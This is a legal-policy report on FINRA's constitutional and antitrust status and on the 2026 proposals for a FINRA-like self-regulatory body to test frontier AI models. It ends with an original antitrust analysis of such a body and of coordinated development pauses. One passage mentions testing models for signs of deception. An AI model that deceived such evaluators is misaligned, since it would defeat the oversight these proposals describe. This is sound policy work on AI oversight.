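The SEC's review protects FINRA against a constitutional challenge as well as an antitrust one. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give a private party governmental power without supervising its use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers, in agreement with miners, set wages and hours for their smaller competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

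FINRA's opponents usually argue that it has too much unsupervised power if it is private, and that its officials hold office unlawfully if it is part of the government. The second argument relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers. FINRA replies that it is private and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. Under a test from a 1995 case about Amtrak, a corporation is part of the government if Congress created it by statute to serve governmental objectives and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. FINRA does not meet this test because private organizations formed it and the government does not choose its board.

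### Expulsion before review

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, brought the most important of these challenges. In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered the firm expelled and required it to pay $2.3 million. The panel found that Alpine had treated customers' securities as abandoned and moved them into its own accounts, according to AltsWire's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine's Challenge to FINRA's Authority*. The panel also found that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees and ordered the firm to stop. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, the Department of Enforcement accused it of disobeying the order to stop and began an expedited proceeding that could have led to its immediate expulsion.

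Alpine, which had sued FINRA in October 2022, asked the courts to intervene. In July 2023 the D.C. Circuit (2023) halted the expedited proceeding while it considered the case. Judge Justin Walker noted in a concurrence that expulsion was known as the "corporate death penalty." In November 2024 the court held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or Alpine's time to request that review had run out. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend an expulsion during an appeal, but the SEC did not have to agree. The court thought that letting a private body put a firm out of business before any government review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine.

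The ruling covered only a narrow set of circumstances, as Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* observed. The court let FINRA continue the proceeding as long as it did not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the expulsion. Walker, dissenting in part, would have stopped the proceeding altogether. The majority's reasoning also applies less easily to individuals. A person whom FINRA bars can do other work while appealing to the SEC, but a firm that exists only to trade securities may not survive that long. This difference makes sense as a measure of urgent harm but is less convincing as a constitutional principle, because in both cases FINRA's sanction takes effect before the government has considered it.

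The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reports that the Trump administration had opposed the appeal without defending FINRA's structure. The administration argued only that a dispute over a preliminary injunction was a poor occasion to decide such large questions. After the 2024 ruling, FINRA said it would adapt its procedures, and the Washington Examiner article reports that it changed its rules.

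Alpine and an affiliated firm, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, still wanted a court to declare the whole system unconstitutional. Judge Beryl Howell dismissed their complaint on April 23, 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts, holding that it was a private entity and that the SEC supervised it sufficiently, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. On the remaining count, she held that the firms had to take their claim to a jury trial right directly to a federal appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine planned to appeal.

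Other courts have sent challengers back to the usual route of review. In March 2026 Judge Matthew Orso dismissed a broker's constitutional suit in North Carolina because the Fourth Circuit could already review the broker's case, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026). In FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026), a FINRA hearing officer also rejected constitutional objections, refusing to dismiss charges of poor supervision against Jeffrey Stanley or to give him a jury. People in Stanley's position may therefore have to complete a FINRA hearing and an SEC appeal before a court considers whether the hearing was constitutional.

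### The horseracing cases

Congress copied the securities model in the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020. The Act recognized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's oversight. Four of its nine board members come from the industry.

Congress did not at first give the FTC the power to rewrite the Authority's rules, as the SEC can rewrite FINRA's. The FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for example, the agency told them it could not question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit struck down this arrangement in 2022, and Congress responded by giving the FTC the same power to rewrite rules that the SEC has. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree that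 this change fixed the problem with rulemaking, but they disagree about enforcement.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider their rulings on the horseracing law in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, the Court had allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy program. The company prepared financial projections, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could revise them before they took effect. The Sixth Circuit upheld the horseracing law again in December 2025. The Fifth Circuit struck down the law's enforcement provisions on June 11, 2026.

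Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, emphasized that the Authority or its private contractor could investigate, search, bring charges and impose a fine before the FTC became involved. In one case investigators searched a woman's barn and her mother's car, and the Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. She appealed to the FTC but settled with the Authority, so the FTC never ruled. The Authority's penalties take effect at once unless an administrative law judge or the FTC suspends them. The Authority can also sue in federal court for an injunction, and the Act gives the FTC no part in that decision. Duncan compared the arrangement to letting private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers on the grounds that the mayor could later cancel the fines.

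In Sauer, Shumate and colleagues' *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), the Justice Department defended the law with the example of a jockey whom the Authority penalizes, after watching a video of the race, for striking a horse too often with a riding crop. The department argued that the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole, the department argued that one valid use of the law's enforcement powers was enough to defeat them. The Sixth Circuit added that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before any enforcement action. Duncan answered that Congress had given those powers to the Authority and that an agency could not reassign them by rule.

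The riding-crop example is a good answer to the claim that every penalty is unlawful, at least if the FTC suspends the penalty until it has looked at the video. The example does not justify the lawsuits, because the FTC has no comparable chance to review a decision to sue. Immediate penalties also raise a problem similar to the one in *Alpine*, where the sanction could have done its damage before the SEC considered the case.

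Duncan distinguished FINRA because the SEC can enforce the law itself and FINRA cannot bring lawsuits to enforce it. He did not say whether FINRA was constitutional. His reasoning could still be used against FINRA, which also investigates and charges people without asking the SEC first. He observed that the older decisions upholding securities SROs had not considered a nondelegation challenge to the SROs' executive power.

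The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. That request and others were still pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Eighth Circuit, which had earlier upheld the law, had not issued its new decision by late June, as D'Angelo noted in *HISA Federal Litigation Update* (2026).

### Two reasons for government review

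Antitrust law and the Constitution both limit private regulation, but they address different wrongs. In *Carter Coal*, a constitutional case, the Supreme Court objected to letting businesses govern competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. Five years later, in the antitrust case *Fashion Originators' Guild*, it objected to dress manufacturers setting up their own courts. A boycott violates the Sherman Act because it restrains competition, whether or not the competitors have governmental power. A private body that exercises federal power no public official controls can violate the nondelegation doctrine even if it doesn't harm competition.

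Agency review therefore matters differently in antitrust and constitutional cases. In an antitrust case, it gives the court a reason to leave the conduct to the agency, and that reason is much weaker if the agency never reviews the conduct. The Seventh Circuit refused immunity in 1992 because the CFTC's scrutiny had been "casual and modest." The Constitution requires less thorough review, at least for recommendations like those in *Consumers' Research*. The Court held it was enough that those recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given." An SRO whose agency approved its rules almost automatically might survive a constitutional challenge and still be open to an antitrust suit.

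The timing of SEC review matters more under the Constitution than it does for implied immunity. In *Alpine*, the D.C. Circuit objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had considered the merits. Later review may be enough for implied immunity, because the SEC still exercises its authority and a court could still contradict it. A lawyer designing an SRO only to avoid antitrust liability might therefore let expulsions take effect too soon.

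### How closely the SEC looks

*Alpine* and the 1975 Amendments ensure that the SEC has an opportunity to review an expulsion, but they do not guarantee that it will review it thoroughly. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* found that agencies defer to SROs' rules and orders, and that courts then defer to the agencies. Courts therefore treat a decision as the agency's own judgment even if the agency mostly accepted the SRO's. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the SEC regularly inspected FINRA's examination and disciplinary programs but gave little or no attention to other areas, such as its governance and executive pay.

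The SEC sometimes reverses FINRA. It vacated $1.6 million in fines against Scottsdale and its officers, along with a lifetime ban on the firm's founder, in a decision that the defense lawyers called "extremely rare," according to Law360's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*. Counting reversals cannot show whether they are rare because the SEC defers too much or because FINRA usually gets its cases right.

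A dispute over arbitration is more direct evidence of weak oversight. In 2021 a financial company asked the SEC to repeal or amend three FINRA rules that require members to arbitrate certain disputes, arguing that they conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act. The SEC refused. On July 21, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal and told it to reconsider (Orrick, *D.C. Circuit remands SEC's denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge*, 2026). A challenger can therefore use the courts to make the SEC justify leaving a FINRA rule alone, though in this case it took five years.

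Critics also doubt that an industry should write its own rules. *Between Contract and Command* describes how early self-policing let established brokers raise costs for smaller ones and lobby for barriers to entry. The ban on unnecessary burdens on competition addresses that danger, but depends on the SEC noticing when a rule that protects investors also protects large firms. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes the Appointments Clause objection to FINRA and extends it to a similar body for AI. FINRA maintains that self-regulation supports the fairness and integrity of American markets.

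Boustead Securities and two other plaintiffs allege in a suit filed in Delaware in 2026 that a public FINRA complaint can immediately cut off a firm's access to the market (Shumaker, *FINRA Under Fire*, 2026). If they are right, a firm could lose its business before FINRA has proved anything, and the SEC's power to delay or reverse an expulsion would come too late to help.

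## Proposals in 2026 for a self-regulatory body for AI

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a body like FINRA for the companies that build frontier AI. By the end of July, Google and the head of Google DeepMind had published similar plans, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped draft another.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argued that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors to faster rivals. He gave the example of Anthropic, which had dropped a safety commitment because it didn't want to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead." Rules that bound every leading company would remove that disadvantage. Thomas wanted the industry to draft them because it knows the most about its own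 models and can revise rules faster than Congress can. He also thought lawsuits would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Under his plan, Congress would create a new federal agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join an SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as that SRO. The Forum already coordinated work on risk among its members, which included every major frontier lab except xAI, but it had no statutory authority and no supervisor.

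If a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further safety tests before releasing it. If the company released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, or in extreme cases bar it from operating. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Events in June made the leading companies more interested in a predictable procedure. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to disable the model temporarily. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive.

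Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which linked to Thomas's article, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization," or FARO. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would oversee it, and its board would include independent directors and company representatives. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first, a frontier model could be defined as any model whose training took 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). A better test, to be used later, would be whether the model could meaningfully help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon of mass destruction.

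Until the FARO had its own technical standards, each company would publish its own safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. The company could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Later audits could examine the models themselves. Google was unclear about how much of this would be compulsory. It suggested in its paper that companies "could be required" to submit to the later audits, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, called the audits "independent, voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

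On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing a "Standards Body" modeled on FINRA. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

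Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gave this power as much prominence as the testing. The slowdown is the part of his plan that looks most like an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

The essay won wide support in the industry. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Morgan also listed Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews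 but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a release.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC (reprinted in Claims Journal: *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. It would give AI companies and Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, a larger part in setting safety standards. Bloomberg could not say what tests the administration wanted, who would pay for the regulator or what the SEC would do. By September, it was also unclear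 who would supervise the regulator. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) said that the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official.

### What each proposal specifies

Thomas (2026) thought the other proposals had left out the details that would decide whether an SRO worked. He tried to supply them in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published on July 30, and changed several details of his own earlier proposal. He now wanted to build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, rather than create a new agency. Companies would elect the industry's board members together instead of each having a seat. Funding would come from a charge on providers of computing power, not from the labs.

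| Feature | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Treasury draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Congress, with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act until then | Not specified | Not specified | Apparently an executive order |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, above thresholds such as computing power and revenue | Yes, for developers of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | Developers of frontier models "would become" members; no penalty for refusing | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Not reported |
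| Supervisor | A new agency | An agency built from CAISI, inside Commerce | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, but no agency named | The SEC or a Treasury official; accounts differ |
| Rule approval | Agency approves; minor changes take effect at once | Supervisor approves every rule and can impose its own | Only a general reference to a government veto | Not specified | Not reported |
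| Sanctions | Fines, suspension of a model, a bar on operating | Extra tests or monitoring by the SRO; suspensions and large fines by the supervisor | Not specified | No U.S. deployment for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | Not reported |
| Appeals | Agency has the final say | SRO board, then supervisor, then federal court | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported |
| Antitrust protection | An exception, with no terms given | An express exception for safety coordination | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported |

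Only Thomas dealt with appeals and antitrust protection, the two subjects that mostly decided *Silver* and the later cases. His April article was too optimistic about antitrust law. He wrote that FINRA can coordinate rivals "without triggering antitrust liability" because Congress put the SRO system into a statute. But the 1934 Act contains no express antitrust exemption, and courts have had to infer whatever immunity securities SROs have. In July he asked Congress to write an exception for AI, though he did not define the "safety coordination" it would cover.

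He also became stricter about rules. In April he would have let an updated benchmark take effect immediately, as minor FINRA rules can. In July he concluded that the Constitution forbids any SRO rule from taking effect without government approval. The supervisor could also ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write one itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas thought this threat was necessary because companies would otherwise write only the minimum the statute required.

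The SRO's staff would audit a model from the selection of its training data until after its release, and would also audit models that a company used only internally. Thomas expected most disputes to end in a settlement that fixed the problem. The SRO could order more tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would reserve its resources for violations that warranted a large fine or the suspension of a released model. This division partly avoids the difficulty in *Alpine*, where a private body could have closed a firm before the government had considered the firm's case. But a model would have to pass the SRO's tests before release, and a company whose model failed could lose months of sales while it appealed. Thomas did not say whether the company could release the model during the appeal.

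### Self-regulation without a new agency

In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) expects companies to regulate themselves sooner than Congress will create anything on this scale, because Congress is slow and divided. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier to challenge agencies' rules, largely ended the courts' deference to agencies' readings of statutes, and strengthened the procedural rights of companies that agencies accuse. Federal AI policy also changes from one president to the next, and the states are writing conflicting rules.

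Gavoor's alternatives range from a voluntary code to an organization with an enforceable rulebook, audits and penalties. Such an organization could discipline a company by withdrawing its membership or certification. The government could strengthen these private rules by tying its purchases to them. Congress could later turn the successful rules into a statute that overrides conflicting state laws. Gavoor argues that a leading AI company could find it economically rational to take part.

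He recognizes antitrust law as the main limit on this approach, and recommends open procedures, due process protections and limits on what companies tell one another. These sensible precautions would not give the organization immunity, because *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* held that procedural protections cannot make a per se illegal boycott lawful. A purely private AI body would have to defend its rules by their effects on competition, so it would have more reason than a supervised SRO to keep its penalties mild.

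Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed a narrower private body modeled on accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up an international committee to write standards. Gadinis said the committee was "a club" for its first quarter century. It changed after the SEC refused to recognize its standards. From 2001 the people who wrote the standards worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 a group of securities regulators received a veto over appointments to the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

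Gadinis proposes that a board like those that set accounting standards write requirements for frontier labs, and that outside auditors check whether the labs meet them. A body that only writes standards has little occasion to organize a boycott. But governments made the accounting standards compulsory, so the model would still need a government official to decide what happens to an AI company that fails its audit.

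### Control by the largest companies

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI SRO might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Graham Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, warned that badly designed regulation could entrench a handful of established companies while the public bore the cost. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), he accepted that SROs could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) went further. In a letter to Senate leaders, it and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies," set binding safety standards.

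Google and Thomas both proposed bodies that would cover only some of AI's harms. Google's FARO would deal with national security and public safety, and Google's paper left matters such as jobs, privacy and copyright to other laws. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argued that Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem, as well as recommending rules. Thomas confined his SRO to catastrophic risks. A narrow remit makes such a body easier to run, but the public would still need other regulators for most of what AI does.

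Thomas responded to concerns about control in several ways. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so he thought the cost of following safety rules would do little to keep out new competitors. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The public could comment on proposed rules, and an agency could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

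The argument about cost is only partly convincing, because a safety rule can hurt one competitor without costing much overall. For example, a company that lets anyone download its model might be unable to meet a requirement that suits companies selling access through their own servers. Thomas observed that every rule affects the companies differently, and he therefore expected vigorous enforcement, since some company would always want its rivals inspected. The same rivalry could also lead a majority of the members to write a rule aimed at the others.

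His method of choosing independent board members would also let the companies block anyone they expected to be too strict. A candidate would need a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. He intended this to produce people whom both groups respected.

Funding creates a similar conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compared company-funded testing to the credit ratings that banks bought for their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommended funding the standards only with money from outside the industry and having the companies pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas's charge on computing power would reduce any one developer's leverage, but less than it first appears, because Google both develops frontier models and rents out computing power.

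### The SEC and the other possible supervisors

Bessent's reported choice of the SEC makes sense if the main qualification is experience with SROs. The CFTC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also supervise SROs under statutes, contrary to Kahn's claim that the SEC was the only federal agency with explicit authority to do so. Thomas objected that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for handling classified information that it would need to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

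Supporters can answer that the SRO's own staff would do the testing. Thomas suggested paying engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would not allow for civil servants, and Hassabis would involve the national laboratories. But an agency would still have to review the SRO's work. If it can't evaluate the SRO's evidence, it will have trouble deciding an appeal, and an antitrust court may doubt that it is really supervising the SRO.

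Secrecy would be a larger problem for an AI body than it is in finance. The Council on Foreign Relations article noted that no FINRA examination had ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but an AI body would produce such information constantly. It would also be an obvious target for foreign spies because it would see unreleased models from every leading lab.

CAISI, which Thomas prefers, has more of the necessary expertise but has been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

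Any of these agencies would answer to the president. Gadinis wrote that after the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the White House controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Thomas concluded that an AI regulator's independence would have to come from the SRO's board, which alone could remove its own members.

### Constitutional objections and the comparison with finance

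The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for limits on government, considers that independence unconstitutional. Morgan, its senior litigation counsel, summed up the Appointments Clause objection to FINRA, and to any AI body like it, by writing that "the presidency can't be privatized." On his view, Thomas's board would be more objectionable the better it served its purpose of staying independent of presidents.

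Courts have so far not accepted this objection to FINRA, but Judge Howell's reasons for dismissing Alpine's challenge would help an AI SRO only if it had similar origins and supervision. Thomas suggested that Congress might name the first independent board members in the statute. That would make the body look more governmental than FINRA, whose board the government does not choose.

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier expects government control over a self-regulatory body for AI to grow steadily, as the SEC's control over securities SROs has since 1934. He argues that a body that can keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market would need close government supervision to satisfy the Constitution, and that this supervision would cause the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

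Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies. One that tested for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them and define which models counted as frontier. The private bodies could test and audit, but any decision to punish a company or block a model would belong to an agency, or take effect only after an agency had promptly reviewed it. Frazier would also have Congress set deadlines for review and decide whether a company could release a model under temporary safeguards while it appealed.

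Frazier's separation of testing from punishment is the best part of his plan because it puts government review before the most damaging decisions. His division by subject is less persuasive. A general-purpose model can raise cyber and biological risks at once, so its developer might need approval from several bodies with different tests. Frazier acknowledged that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, and he proposed a common minimum standard in response. CAISI would then do some of the work of the central regulator he wanted to avoid.

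### The record of self-regulation in finance

Critics also question whether FINRA works well enough to copy, and Kahn gathered some of the complaints about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favoring the brokerage firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted," it labeled none, although a consulting firm that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that it thought qualified.

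Thomas conceded that financial SROs had suffered scandals but thought a new SRO could learn from them. After the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal over how dealers quoted stock prices, the SEC required more diverse boards with seats for the public. FINRA created a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. He added that the SEC had repeatedly compared SROs with other designs and found that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweighed the danger of industry control.

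These examples show that the system can improve, but both reforms came after investors had lost money. That is a poor precedent for an AI SRO, which Thomas justified by the need to prevent irreversible harm. The SEC's favorable verdict also carries less weight than an outsider's would, because the SEC supervises the system it was judging.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

No federal SRO for AI existed in early December 2026, though the administration had put other arrangements in place. *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump signed an order in June for a voluntary federal review of advanced models' national security risks before release. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft of a second order, which called for an SRO for the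 companies with the most advanced models. Thomas thought that even a signed order would not be enough, because an SRO needed a statute to make membership compulsory and its rules binding.

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner still supported the idea in early September, a year after the publication had argued for abolishing financial SROs. Trump was less encouraging, posting on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

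In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By December 4 it had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Google had also proposed outside audits, but under an industry-funded body with its own board.

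Congress was also moving toward direct regulation. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. A month later, Hashim and Irwin thought a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was still a long way from agreement. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that favored a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

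None of the three leading bills relies on an SRO. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a license before release, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

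The bill in Congress that came closest to private regulation was an earlier one from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have required large developers to hire private auditors, licensed by CAISI, to check their safety frameworks and report to CAISI. These auditors would not have been an SRO, because the AI companies would not have jointly written rules for one another or punished those who broke them.

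## How the antitrust cases would apply to an AI self-regulatory body

No court has decided an antitrust case against an AI self-regulatory body. The worked example below is original analysis that applies the earlier decisions to a hypothetical body, so its results are predictions.

Suppose the leading American AI developers set up a body to test frontier models. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services and together control much of the computing power that smaller developers rent. The body withholds approval of a member's new model until the model passes more tests. It tells its members and other cloud providers to stop serving a developer that never joined, without giving that developer a hearing. It also arranges for all its members to stop training new models for six months.

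The table shows how a court would probably treat each act under four legal arrangements. The federal statute in the third row requires an agency to approve the body's rules and hear appeals but does not mention antitrust law.

| Legal footing | Delaying a member's model | Cutting off a nonmember without a hearing | Six-month halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary body | Probably lawful if independent experts apply a published test | Probably illegal, perhaps per se | Probably illegal, perhaps per se |
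| Executive order alone | Same as for a voluntary body | Same as for a voluntary body | Same as for a voluntary body |
| Federal statute | Probably immune | Uncertain; no immunity if the nonmember cannot appeal to the agency | Probably immune if the statute covers halts and the agency approves this one |
| State charter | Immune if state policy clearly allows it and a state official reviews the merits | Probably illegal, because no official reviewed it | Immune only if state law clearly provides for halts and an official approves this one |

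Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so on any of these bases a developer could delay its own model, and a cloud provider could drop a customer on its own judgment, with little risk under that section.

### The Frontier Model Forum and other voluntary bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest existing example of a voluntary body. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No statute gives it a mandate and no agency reviews its decisions, so it has no basis to claim implied immunity. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a court would judge its actions by their effect on competition, not by whether it held hearings.

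The Forum's work so far carries little antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) describes a fund for independent research and a voluntary arrangement for sharing information among members, neither of which limits what a member may sell.

The Forum has been cautious all the same. American companies accuse Chinese labs of industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model to copy its abilities. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane of the Law Reform Institute.

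Two old cases suggest that the Forum's lawyers drew the line in a sensible place. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information that helped them detect contractors who were claiming cement for the same job from several suppliers. Each company still decided for itself how to treat a dishonest customer. The dress manufacturers in *Fashion Originators' Guild* agreed to boycott shops that sold copied designs, and they lost their case. AI companies that share the signs of a suspicious account resemble the cement makers, but they begin to resemble the Guild if they agree to close every account on a common list.

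A voluntary body that delays a member's model has a fairly good antitrust defense. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff might struggle to show that delaying one model by a few weeks for more testing harmed competition while rival models stayed on sale. The body would need to keep the member's competitors out of the decision, since it could be liable under *Hydrolevel* for a biased ruling. It would also need to avoid an agreement that nobody will host an unapproved model, which would resemble the refusal to supply gas for unapproved burners in *Radiant Burners*.

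An AI self-regulatory body would have a harder time making a safety argument than the engineers who wrote the boiler code did. That code protected people who bought boilers, so it could make the market work better for them. A company that pays for an AI model is not the likely victim if someone else uses the model to make a weapon. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's claim that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." An AI body would do better to argue that its tests give customers reliable information about models they could not easily evaluate themselves.

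Cutting off the nonmember would be much harder to defend. A developer can't operate without computing power, just as a burner can't work without gas, and the body would be pressing suppliers to deny a rival what it needs. The members would also have market power and would struggle to show that the cutoff made the market more efficient. These are the main signs of a per se illegal boycott under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, and giving the developer a hearing would not make the cutoff lawful. The body could more safely publish its evidence about the developer and let each cloud provider decide independently whether to serve it.

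### A halt that binds everyone

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers how a court might treat such an arrangement. It describes a coordinated pause as possibly the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are restricting output, which is ordinarily illegal per se.

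Felstead used a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how antitrust risk depends on the way AI companies commit to pausing work. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. There is little antitrust risk if each company makes its own decision under public pressure, and the most if the companies formally agree to pause. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work.

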